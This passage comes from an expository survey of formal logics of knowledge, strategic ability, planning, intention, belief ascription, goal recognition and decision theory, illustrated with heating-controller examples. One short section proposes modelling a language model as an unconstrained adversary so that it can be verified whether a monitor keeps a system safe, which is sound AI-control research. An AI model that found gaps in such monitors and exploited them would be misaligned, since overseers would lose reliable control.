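Suppose the robots observe the environment, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything, and that *p* has no effect on their communication. If *p* were false, neither robot would know that it was false. Bob could then tell Alice "I don't know *p*", and Alice could conclude that *p* is false. But two robots can't discover a fact about the weather just by talking if their pooled observations didn't settle it. So *p* must be true. This argument works in every global state compatible with Alice's local state, so Alice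 knows *p*, which contradicts the initial description.

If *p* is "the line between us is up", Alice can reach that state easily. She sends "Hello", Bob receives it, and he now knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't, but she knows that if it is down, Bob can't tell whether she sent anything. The earlier argument fails because Bob could not send his message over a dead line. What a component can know therefore depends on details such as whether the environment affects the messages, and a designer has to check these details before relying on the general laws.

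### Knowing everything that follows

The usual objection to possible-worlds models of knowledge is that they imply *logical omniscience*. If φ is true in all the worlds compatible with what someone knows, then so is everything that φ implies. In these models, a person therefore knows every logical consequence of what they know. No real person does, since someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems.

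This is much less of a problem on the external reading. Suppose a component's local state contains the number 8,633. In every global state where it does, the stored number is 89 times 97, so the component knows the number's factors. This means only that its local state determines what the factors are. The modeller did the multiplication, and attributing this knowledge to the component doesn't imply that it could do the same.

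The designer's conclusions don't depend on the word "know". A designer who proves that an alarm's state shows whether the door is open has learned something useful about the alarm, even if the alarm can do nothing with the consequences. One might object that calling this knowledge avoids the problem by changing the subject, and that a component that can't use a fact doesn't know it. The objection has some merit, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling's more cautious phrase, that a machine "carries the information", would often be better.

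The objection returns when the component has to use what follows from its information. A component that must print the two factors needs a procedure for finding them, and external knowledge doesn't provide one. The same gap appears in describing what a component with limited information can do.

### Having a winning move without knowing which

In a variant of the heating example without a window, the heater has a switch with positions 0 and 1, and an electrician has connected only one position, called the wiring bit, to the heating element. The room warms if the switch matches the wiring bit and stays cold otherwise. The controller receives the temperature as input, but not the wiring bit.

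Once the electrician has finished, there are two possible states. The winning move is 0 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X warm is true in both. Because the formula is true in every state compatible with what the controller sees, the controller also *knows*, by the definition of knowledge, that it can warm the room at the next step, even though it has no way of choosing the right position.

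Jamroga's *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) discusses a similar puzzle, due to Pierre-Yves Schobbens. A robber faces a vault with a one-digit code, 0 or 1, and a wrong guess sets off the alarm. Simply adding a knowledge operator to ATL yields the conclusion that the robber can open the vault and knows that he can. The problem is the order of the quantifiers, since this conclusion requires only that each state have a move that works, not that a single move work in every state.

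The usual fix is to allow only *uniform* strategies. A strategy *s* is uniform for a player if *s*(*q*) = *s*(*q*′) whenever the player cannot distinguish *q* from *q*′. The plan "0 if the bit is 0, 1 if the bit is 1" is not uniform, since it picks different moves in states the controller cannot distinguish. The two uniform strategies for a single try are "0" and "1", and each fails in one of the states.

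Even with this repair, "the controller can warm the room" could mean several things. Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, each stronger than the one before. Here is how they apply if the controller gets one try:

| Meaning of "can warm the room" | Before the electrician chooses | After the electrician chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Some plan works, even if it depends on facts the controller can't see | yes | yes |
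| Some uniform strategy works | no | yes |
| The controller knows that some uniform strategy works | no | yes |
| For some uniform strategy, the controller knows that it works | no | no |

The last column has a "yes" for a uniform strategy because, if the bit is in fact 0, "switch to 0" is a uniform strategy that succeeds, and an observer who can see the wiring could tell the controller to use it. Jamroga calls this *objective* ability. The last row is *subjective* ability, which is closest to what people mean by knowing how to do something.

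If the controller gets more than one try and has memory, it can warm the room within two steps. It switches to 0, sees whether the room warms, and switches to 1 if it doesn't. A controller without memory can't do this, because the room is cold after a failed try, as it was at the start, and a uniform strategy without memory has to make the same move again. With perfect information, players can achieve any ATL goal without memory if they can achieve it at all.

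A group can fail even if its members have all the information they need between them. Suppose a meter can read the wiring bit but has no switch. The meter and the controller together still have no winning uniform strategy for the next step, because each must act on its own local state. The meter first needs a way to pass its reading to the controller. Jamroga notes that if the members of a group can share everything they know and fully coordinate, the logic can treat them as a single agent. Whether a group counts as one agent here therefore depends on what each member can observe.

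Logical omniscience remains a problem even in the last row of the table. Suppose the heater has a keypad and a display instead of a switch. The display shows the product of two very large primes, and the heater comes on only if someone enters the smaller prime. The displayed number determines the answer, so "enter the smaller factor" is a uniform strategy that works in every state. The logic therefore counts the controller as knowing how to warm the room, although it may have no practical way of finding the factor. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a stronger level of ability that addresses this problem, but Jamroga points out that these logics can't express it because they contain no problem-solving procedure.

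### What it costs to check

*Model checking* means determining by computer whether a formula is true in a given model. For ATL with perfect information, this takes little computation. To find the states where *A* can eventually force φ, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is already true. It adds every state from which *A* can force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until there is nothing to add. In the original heating example, the heater alone can't force a cold room to become warm, so the set stays at {warm}. The heater and window together can, so the algorithm adds "cold" and stops.

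This takes time proportional to *m* × ℓ, where *m* is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. But *m* grows exponentially with the number of players, as Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* (2010). The heating model has 2 states with 4 combinations of moves each, which makes 8 transitions. With 30 devices that each have two moves, every state would have over a billion outgoing transitions.

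The algorithm fails under imperfect information. In the wiring example, it would work backwards and mark both states as winning, using 0 in one and 1 in the other. A correct method has to fix a whole uniform strategy and then test it, because choosing a move in one state also fixes the move in every state that looks the same.

| What the players see and remember | Cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|
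| the whole state, with or without memory | polynomial time (P-complete) |
| part of the state, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| part of the state, full memory, formulas about single players only | exponential time (EXPTIME-complete) |
| part of the state, full memory, formulas about groups | undecidable |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in NP, such as whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a given logical formula. No known method for the hardest problems in this class avoids exponential time in the worst case. Jamroga and Dix established that model checking has this complexity in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2006), after first publishing a different result. Bulling and colleagues also had to correct a claim that one-step formulas stay easy to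 check when players have imperfect information. They do for groups of up to two players, but the problem is NP-hard for larger groups.

Alur and colleagues proved the exponential-time result for games in which players take turns. They also reported that the problem is undecidable for groups, relying on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Tiplea proved this formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They showed how to build a game that simulates any given Turing machine. An algorithm that could check every such game could therefore determine whether any given program runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

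Some restrictions make the problem decidable again. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed that the problem is decidable when observation is hierarchical, meaning that the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. A control room and its field devices would meet this condition if the control room sees everything the devices see and the devices can be ranked in the same way, but not if two devices each see something the other misses.

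### Groups of language-model agents

These logics look well suited to groups of language-model agents, which take turns, have different information and sometimes work against each other, but very little work has applied them to such groups. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses this kind of verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its own software checks each message as the agents send it, which is fast enough for live use but does not verify all the ways a negotiation could go.

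Recent research on the logics themselves has mostly gone in other directions. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a new tool for verifying strategic abilities, and *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of ATL to rockets. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), language models turn ordinary sentences into formulas for the modeller, but they are not the players being modelled.

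One promising use would be to treat a language model as an opponent that may make any move, and use the formula ⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩G safe to check whether a monitoring program can still keep the system safe. The modeller would not have to predict what the language model will do or decide whether it is an agent.

The game is difficult to model because a language model's move can be any text, so the modeller would have to sort its outputs into a manageable number of types, such as "reads a file" or "sends an email". The proof would then take into account only the differences between those types. If a harmless email and one containing a password count as the same move, the monitor has to block both or allow both.

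## Beliefs, goals and plans as parts of a model

An ATL formula can be true because a winning strategy exists, even if nobody has found it. A *planner* is a program that searches for a winning strategy, usually in a simpler setting called classical planning, where a single system acts and every action has a known result. Classical planning uses the simplest notion of a goal in artificial intelligence.

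### A goal as a condition to reach

A planning problem in the standard Strips notation has four parts, ⟨*F*, *I*, *A*, *G*⟩. *F* is a set of basic facts that can be true or false. *I* contains the facts that are true at the start, and *G* contains those that must be true at the end. *A* is the set of actions. Each action *a* has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds, Add(*a*), and a list of facts it deletes, Del(*a*). The system can take action *a* in state *s* if all the preconditions are true in *s*, and the next state is then (*s* ∪ Add(*a*)) \ Del(*a*).

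Suppose a single controller now runs both the heater and the window. At the start the window is open, the heater is off and the room is cold, so *I* is empty.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut the window | none | window shut | nothing |
| open the window | none | nothing | window shut, room warm |
| switch on | none | heater on | nothing |
| wait | heater on, window shut | room warm | nothing |

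Let *G* be {room warm}. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from *I* to a state containing everything in *G*. A shortest plan is to shut the window, switch on the heater and wait, which takes three actions.

The goal here is only a set of facts. The definition doesn't require anything to want a warm room, or to keep the room warm after the plan ends. It also doesn't specify whose goal it is. A homeowner could choose the goal, a remote server could compute the plan, and a controller that stores only the three commands could carry it out.

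### Adding commitment

Human intentions involve more than this. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a kind of commitment. Someone who intends to take the train tomorrow stops comparing it with other ways to travel and plans the rest of the day around it. *Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) logics are attempts to formalize this commitment.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built an influential one out of possible worlds. In their logic an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its beliefs, and its goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen to aim for. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if it meets three conditions:

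- it believes that *p* is false now;
- it has the goal that *p* will be true later;
- it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

A controller behaves as if it had a persistent goal when it keeps the heater running until the thermometer shows a warm room or a fault light shows that the heating element has burnt out. To *intend* an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it right after believing that one is about to do it. The required belief rules out doing it by accident, so Sergot's unwitting agents intend nothing in this sense.

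The worlds an agent aims for must be among those it believes possible. This has the odd result that whatever an agent believes to be inevitable is also one of its goals. If the controller believes that the moon will rise, it has the goal that the moon will rise.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave beliefs, desires and intentions separate sets of worlds, and made each world a branching tree of possible futures. As a result, a patient in their logic can believe that a trip to the dentist will inevitably hurt, and intend to go, without intending to be hurt.

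These logics are meant to give a complete account of agency. *Theories of Agency* (1994) states that such an account has to explain how an agent's information relates to its desires, how both change over time, how the environment affects them, and how they lead to action. It calls this the most significant problem that agent theorists face.

BDI logics also have a *grounding* problem, because their possible worlds need not correspond to anything in a program. Interpreted systems avoid this problem for knowledge by using the global states of an actual machine as their worlds. An engineer has no similar rule for identifying which worlds a heating controller desires. A proof that any agent with certain intentions will eventually warm the room is therefore of little use to the engineer, who can't check whether this controller has those intentions.

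A theory of agency is *computationally grounded* if its terms can be interpreted in a concrete model of computation. Leask's *GROVE* offers a grounded BDI model, in which intentions correspond to constraints and preferences on the ways a program's plans could run. This grounding depends on the explicit plans in BDI programs, so the model doesn't cover systems without them, such as thermostats.

### Beliefs and intentions as databases

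Yoav Shoham, who gave the light-switch example, started from the program instead. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), he treats intention as a problem of managing stored data. While a planner works out what to do, it needs somewhere to keep its assumptions about the world and the actions it has already settled on. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) describes this as a planner with two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. Each database must be consistent, both internally and with the other.

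An intention in this scheme is an entry such as "switch on at time 2". Under Shoham's consistency conditions, the database may contain at most one intended action for each time. For each intended action, it must also contain the belief that the action's effects will come about, and it must not contain the belief that the action's preconditions will be false. It need not contain the belief that the preconditions will be true, because the planner may not yet have worked out how to bring them about.

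Suppose the controller has stored the plan "shut the window at 1, switch on at 2, wait at 3" and the belief that the room will then be warm. A sensor reports that the window has jammed open. The controller now believes that a precondition for waiting will be false, so it must delete the plan to wait, along with the belief that the room will be warm. If the homeowner instead cancels the heating, the controller also drops that belief, but it keeps every belief that didn't depend on its plan. New information about the world can change intentions, but a change of intention can only add or remove beliefs about what the intended actions would achieve.

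Shoham describes the scheme as a generalisation of AGM, the standard theory of how to revise a consistent set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. AGM is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

The scheme solves the grounding problem for systems built this way, since a programmer can print out both databases and read them. It does so by reducing an intention to a scheduled action, which is enough for designers but is not an analysis of human commitment. The approach does not help with a machine that somebody else built, or one that has no such databases.

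### Ascribing beliefs from outside

John McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to machines is perhaps never logically required, and that this holds even for people. But he thought it can be worth doing even for a program whose code is available, because the code may be harder to understand or calculate with.

Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that computer scientists describe programs at a *knowledge level*, above the level of the programming language. At this level a system has only goals, knowledge and actions, connected by one principle: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell recognised that this leaves much undetermined, such as which action the system will take when two lead to the same goal.

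Neither proposal includes a method for finding the beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) set out to supply one in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*. They distinguished the question of *grounding*, which is what connects a system's beliefs to its program or physical parts, from the question of *adequacy*, which is when a modeller may treat something as having beliefs.

They ground beliefs in what the system does. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (1995), also by Brafman and Tennenholtz, begins with the local states and possible worlds of an interpreted system and adds three parts:

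- a *belief assignment*, which picks out some of the worlds possible in each local state as plausible;
- a *utility function* over the ways things could go from here;
- a *decision criterion*, which ranks courses of action by how they turn out in the plausible worlds.

A belief assignment may leave out the actual world, so beliefs, unlike external knowledge, can be false. The *agency hypothesis*, which connects the parts to behaviour, is that in every local state the system follows a course of action that its decision criterion ranks highest. Ascribing beliefs is then a *constraint satisfaction* problem. The modeller supplies the observed behaviour, the utilities and the criterion, and searches for belief assignments that make the hypothesis true.

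With the heater's payoffs as before, "on" yields 0.7 if the window is shut and −0.3 if it is open, and "off" yields 0 either way. The *maximin* criterion picks the action whose worst plausible outcome is best, and *maximax* picks the one whose best plausible outcome is best.

| Window positions treated as plausible | Maximin picks | Maximax picks |
|---|---|---|
| shut only | on | on |
| open only | off | off |
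| shut and open | off | on |

Suppose the heater comes on. A modeller who assumes maximin must conclude that the controller believes the window is shut. A modeller who assumes maximax can conclude only that the controller hasn't ruled this out. The POMDP controller described earlier maximises expected reward, so turning the heater on would mean that it gives a shut window a probability above 0.3. The same action therefore implies a different belief under each of the three assumptions about how the controller decides.

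If the heater stays off and the modeller assumes maximin, two belief assignments fit the behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz recommend the *most general* assignment that fits, meaning the one that treats the most worlds as plausible. Here, that assignment treats both window positions as plausible.

A modeller can learn more from behaviour over time. In one example, a robot looks for a can at one of three places, A, B or C, and can recognise it from two metres away. Its utility is 30 minus the distance it travels in metres. Going to A takes about 11 metres, and going on to B another 4, so visiting A and then B yields 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The modeller sees the robot set off along a path suited to searching both A and B. If the robot believed in only one location, it would head straight there, and if it thought all three plausible, it would do better to go up the middle.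 Assuming the robot decides by maximin, the modeller can ascribe to it the belief that the can is at A or B.

To predict the next move, the modeller updates this belief as the robot gets new information. If the robot comes close enough to see the can at B, only B remains plausible, and the modeller expects the robot to turn towards it. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a belief assignment *admissible* if the system always keeps every plausible world that fits the new information and starts afresh only if none does. They prove that, for a system that forgets nothing, this is equivalent to ranking the possible starting situations by plausibility and always believing in the most plausible ones that remain possible.

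Real systems may update differently, or have no beliefs to update, but a modeller may still be able to ascribe beliefs to them. If a system has finitely many local states, remembers everything and satisfies the *sure-thing principle*, the modeller only needs to be able to ascribe beliefs at the start and at each point where the system has to start afresh. An admissible belief assignment then exists for the whole of its behaviour. The sure-thing principle requires that if a system prefers one action given one set of plausible worlds, and also given another set, it prefers that action given both sets together. An algorithm can construct the most general such assignment in O(*i*²·*m*·*c*) time, where *i* is the number of possible starting situations, *m* is the number of local states the system can reach, and *c* is the time needed to find beliefs for a single local state.

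Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the agency hypothesis by arguing that a device acts on behalf of its designer and reflects the designer's goals and beliefs. This argument is reasonable for a thermostat or a search robot, but weaker for a system whose behaviour comes from training, because the designer may not know what the training produced.

### When a mental-level model exists

*On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) proves that some behaviour fits no set of beliefs and preferences. If all behaviour fitted some set, ascribing beliefs and preferences would convey no information. The paper considers a system that chooses between two actions and whose policy specifies an action for every state of information it could be in. If the modeller may choose any utilities, the policy has a maximin model exactly when it is *closed under unions*. A policy is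 closed under unions if, whenever the system takes the same action when its information leaves open the worlds in *U* as when it leaves open those in *W*, it also takes that action when all the worlds in either set are open.

They illustrate this with a rule for wearing a sweater. The system wears one if it knows that the weather is cold, or knows only that it is cold or mild, and otherwise goes without. The rule is closed under unions, and the maximin utilities in the table below reproduce it. Suppose instead that a system goes without a sweater when it knows the weather is mild and when it knows it is hot, but wears one when it knows only that it is mild or hot. No utilities would make this a maximin policy. For more than two actions, the policy must rank all the actions in each state of information, and the theorem needs a further condition that resembles transitivity.

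A modeller can rule out a model this way only after seeing what the system does when it has different amounts of information. A single observed action always fits some maximin model, since the modeller can give that action the highest utility.

When a model exists, there are usually others. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (1997) shows that the policies with a maximin model are exactly those with a *minmax regret* model. The regret of an action in a given world is the gap between its utility and that of the best action in that world, and minmax regret picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Both sets of utilities below produce the sweater rule:

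| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximin: no sweater | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Minmax regret: sweater | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Minmax regret: no sweater | 10 | 3 | 3 |

For example, if the weather could be cold or mild, the worst outcome under the maximin utilities is 2 with a sweater and 1 without, so the system wears the sweater. Under the other utilities, the largest regret is 1 with a sweater and 2 without, so it wears the sweater here too. Yet the two models ascribe very different preferences. Going without a sweater in the cold is almost the worst outcome in the maximin model, but in the regret model it is better than any outcome in mild or hot weather. The modeller can't tell which model is right by watching what the system wears.

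The same paper shows that if the modeller is free to choose the utilities, adding beliefs, in the form of a ranking of worlds by plausibility, doesn't allow the model to fit any behaviour that it couldn't fit before. Adding beliefs can expand the range of behaviour the model fits only when the modeller has fixed the utilities on other grounds.

If utilities are fixed, a system's behaviour can show that it is ignoring a possibility. Suppose the controller turns the heater on even though its information doesn't rule out an open window. If the window is open, "on" yields −0.3 and "off" would have yielded 0. Pure maximin would have kept the heater off. The modeller can explain the choice by supposing that the controller treats an open window as less plausible than a shut one. Beliefs of this kind fit a whole policy if and only if two conditions hold. First, the comparisons of plausibility must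 not run in a circle, as they would if shut were more plausible than open, open more plausible than half-open, and half-open more plausible than shut. Second, the system's choices when it considers many worlds must agree in a specified way with its choices when it considers only two of them.

Brafman and Tennenholtz give a broader answer to the question of adequacy in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997). They describe a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which a mental-level model exists, and propose two criteria for choosing between models that fit equally well. Under certain conditions these criteria leave only one model, so uniqueness depends on the modeller's criteria as well as on the behaviour. Leonard Savage had earlier proved the best-known theorem of this type, for systems that maximise expected utility.

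### Working back from actions to a goal

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the modeller knows the system's goal and wants to find its beliefs. In *goal recognition*, the observer instead assumes that the system has correct beliefs about its surroundings and infers its goal from its actions.

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that an ordinary planner can do most of the computation needed to infer a goal from observed actions. The observer needs a planning problem without a goal, a set of possible goals with a prior probability *P*(*G*) for each, and a sequence *O* of observed actions, which may have gaps. A plan *complies* with *O* if it contains those actions in that order. Their first method, in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it complies with *O*, and rejects it otherwise.

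This has two drawbacks. If the system takes even a slightly inefficient route, the method may reject every goal, including the true one. It also treats all the remaining goals alike. Suppose a robot that can move only horizontally and vertically starts by moving up, and there are three possible goals above it, one to the left, one directly overhead and one to the right. Each goal has a shortest plan that begins with a move up. But a shortest plan for the left or right goal could also begin with a sideways move, so the upward move is better evidence for the goal overhead.

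Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fixed both problems by running the planner twice for each goal. One run finds *c*(*G*, *O*), the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that complies with the observations. The other finds *c*(*G*, ¬*O*), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not comply. The difference between them is

Δ = *c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, ¬*O*)

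If Δ is negative, doing what the system did is the cheaper way to reach *G*. If it is positive, the system went out of its way, supposing *G* was its goal. Ramírez and Geffner assume that a system is more likely to follow cheap plans than expensive ones, and specifically that

*P*(*O* | *G*) / *P*(¬*O* | *G*) = exp(−βΔ)

where β is a positive number that reflects how strongly the system favours cheap plans. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

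*P*(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Bayes' rule then gives each goal a posterior probability proportional to *P*(*O* | *G*)·*P*(*G*).

Suppose a robot stands on an open grid, with a charger three squares to its right and a door three squares to its left. It can move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and each move carries a penalty of 1. An observer initially considers the charger and the door equally likely to be the robot's goal, and β = 1. The observer then sees the robot move one square to the right.

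| Goal | Cheapest plan with the step | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | *P*(*O* given *G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charger | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |
| door | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 |

The robot would need two extra moves to reach the charger without that first step, because it would have to go round through the next row. It needs two extra moves to reach the door after taking the step, because it has to come back. The charger's posterior probability is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or about 0.88.

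The method is approximate because it considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. If four plans for a goal have the same cost and only one complies with the observations, then Δ = 0 and the method gives *O* a probability of one half. Counting the plans would give it a probability of one quarter.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six planning domains. In each problem they hid a goal, generated a plan for it and revealed some of the plan's actions. When they used an exact planner and revealed 30% of the actions, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in every problem in five domains and in 93% of problems in the sixth, a set of kitchen tasks. But in a domain where the system stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, an average of 3.25 words tied for first at that stage. The exact planner took about 21 minutes for each of those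 problems. A faster planner with a four-minute limit did equally well with 30% of the actions revealed, but worse with 10%.

### When the observed system plans badly

The method can identify a goal even when the agent acts somewhat inefficiently. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, a walker crosses a grid with six possible goals by a route that isn't the shortest to any of them. Their 2009 method would reject all six. The newer one gives three wrong goals higher probability at first, but singles out the right one by the eleventh step. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, so with β = 1 the walker's route is about seven and a half times as likely under goal C as under goal A. The hidden plans were also suboptimal in two of the six test domains, but once half the actions were visible, the exact planner ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in every problem.

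The observer can account for random inefficiency by lowering β. With β = 0.1, the posterior probability that the charger is the robot's goal is only 0.55 after the robot steps right. But the observer has to choose β, and an observer who overestimates how well the robot plans will be too confident about its goal.

Systematic mistakes are worse. If the robot always begins with a step to the right, wherever it is going, that step is no evidence of its goal. The charger's probability should stay at 0.5, but the method still raises it to 0.88. Or if the robot is trying to reach the door but has its map the wrong way round, it will head for the charger, and each step will strengthen the wrong conclusion. No value of β can fix this. The method assumes that the robot knows where everything is, so it has to explain all the robot's behaviour by its goal. A later version works with POMDPs, so it can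 handle a robot that is uncertain where the door is, but it still assumes that the robot tends to choose the actions that look best given what it has observed.

The observer must also supply the possible goals. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* points out that Ramírez and Geffner's method needs a small, explicit set of them in advance. The posterior probabilities over that set always add up to 1, even if the true goal is not in it. If a draught blew a balloon one square to the right across the same floor, the method would also give a probability of 0.88 that the balloon was heading for the charger.

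## How far behaviour fixes beliefs and goals

Goal recognition works only if the observer assumes something about how the observed system plans. Economists met the same difficulty in studying people. Even if an observer knew what someone would choose in every possible situation, it would still be unclear how much those choices determine about what the person believes and wants.

### From preferences to numbers

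A *representation theorem* is a proof that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some quantity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved an early one in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it assumes four things about a system's preferences:

- For any two lotteries, the system prefers one or is indifferent.
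- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

There is then a utility function such that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale. For example, we can give a cold room a utility of 0 and a warm room a utility of 1. If the system is indifferent between a mild room for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of a warm room and a 40% chance of a cold one, the mild room has a utility of 0.6.

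In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that does not take the probabilities as given. His *acts* assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a system's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function *p*, together with a utility function *u*, such that it prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

Σ *p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*(*s*)·*u*(*g*(*s*))

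where the sums run over the states *s*. One of the axioms is that a preference between two acts must not depend on states in which both have the same consequence. Savage's proof needs infinitely many states, but *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points to similar results for finitely many.

The probabilities come from preferences between bets. If a system prefers a bet that yields a warm room when the window is shut to one that yields a warm room when it is open, then *p* assigns a probability above one half to the window being shut.

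Neither theorem assumes anything about how a system arrives at its preferences. But the preferences have to cover acts the system could never perform, such as one that warms the room only if the window is open. A thermostat's behaviour doesn't include choices like that, so a modeller who applies Savage's theorem to it has to invent most of the preferences.

### Two readings of the same theorem

Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two views of what these probabilities and utilities are. On the *behaviouristic* reading, they only represent preferences, so a system that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities. On the *mentalistic* reading, they are psychologically real. Economists typically adopt the first reading and philosophers the second. Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing what people do,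 but that normative uses of the theory need the behaviouristic one.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mentalistic reading as the one that fits good scientific practice. They count preferences and probabilities as mental states because these play the roles of desire and belief in explaining choices. This test doesn't rule out machines in advance, since it depends on a state's role and not on what the state is made of. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that even people who want everyday psychological explanations should interpret preferences behaviouristically.

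Replacing expected utility with a theory meant to be closer to real psychology may not settle how far behaviour fixes beliefs and goals. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2024) argues that some of these theories describe mechanisms too demanding for real people to carry out, even unconsciously. If he is right, as-if models are as normal for people as for thermostats.

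### Different beliefs, same choices

The theorems alone don't support the mentalistic reading. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided the decision rule changes too. His example replaces *p* with

*c* = 9*p* + 1

and replaces expected utility with the sum of *c*·*u* − *u* over the states. Since (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*, the new total is always nine times the expected utility, and it ranks all acts in the same order.

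With the heater's usual payoffs, "on" yields 0.7 if the window is shut and −0.3 if it is open, and "off" yields 0. If *p*(shut) = 0.4, the expected utility of "on" is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.1. In Zynda's version, *c*(shut) = 4.6 and *c*(open) = 6.4. The scoring rule subtracts 1 from each value of *c* before multiplying it by the payoff, so "on" scores 3.6 × 0.7 − 5.4 × 0.3 = 0.9. Switching on scores higher than "off" in both versions, but *c* is not a probability function, because it gives "shut or open" the value 10, which is neither 1 nor the sum of 4.6 and 6.4.

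A mentalist can reply that *p* and *c* are two notations for the same beliefs, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a version of this reply, which seems right for Zynda's example, where the controller rates an open window as more likely than a shut one on both scales.

The same paper also covers a case that is harder to dismiss. If the value of a consequence may depend on the state in which it occurs, almost any probabilities will fit the same choices. Suppose a second modeller says the controller assigns a probability of 0.8 to the window being shut. To compensate, this modeller halves the value of everything that happens when the window is shut and triples the value of everything that happens when it is open. The score for "on" is now 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.9, which is again 0.1. The first modeller says the controller thinks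 the window is probably open, while the second says it thinks the window is probably shut but cares six times as much about what happens if it is open. Both models give every act the same score, so no choice between acts can show which is right.

Savage's theorem gives a unique answer because it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. This assumption is often a sensible way to describe a system, but preferences alone can't show that it is correct.

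The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that in economics, choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. If a homeowner turns a dial to the left and the house gets colder, she may want a colder house, or she may want a warmer one and have misread the dial. Guala, in *Preferences*, treats preferences themselves as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes. He denies that they are either patterns of behaviour or mental states.

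### From a policy to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy instead of preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, an observer has the policy, or examples of it, and searches for the reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model human and animal learning and to obtain reward functions for building artificial agents. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does.

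In the standard version, the observer knows how the environment works and deals with Hausman's point by assuming that the system knows it too. McGregor and colleagues instead let the ascribed environment vary along with the goal.

Many rewards still fit the observed policy, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Most later work instead assumes *noisy rationality*, in which a system chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Ramírez and Geffner's exponential formula for goal recognition is the same kind of assumption.

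Noisy rationality narrows the options but still leaves a whole family of rewards. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Replacing the reward *r* with

*r*′ = *r* + Φ(present state) − γ·(expected Φ of the next state)

leaves the policy unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to such changes, which researchers call *shaping*, however much data the observer has.

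Suppose the window is permanently shut, so that the room is warm at the next step exactly when the heater is on. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold.

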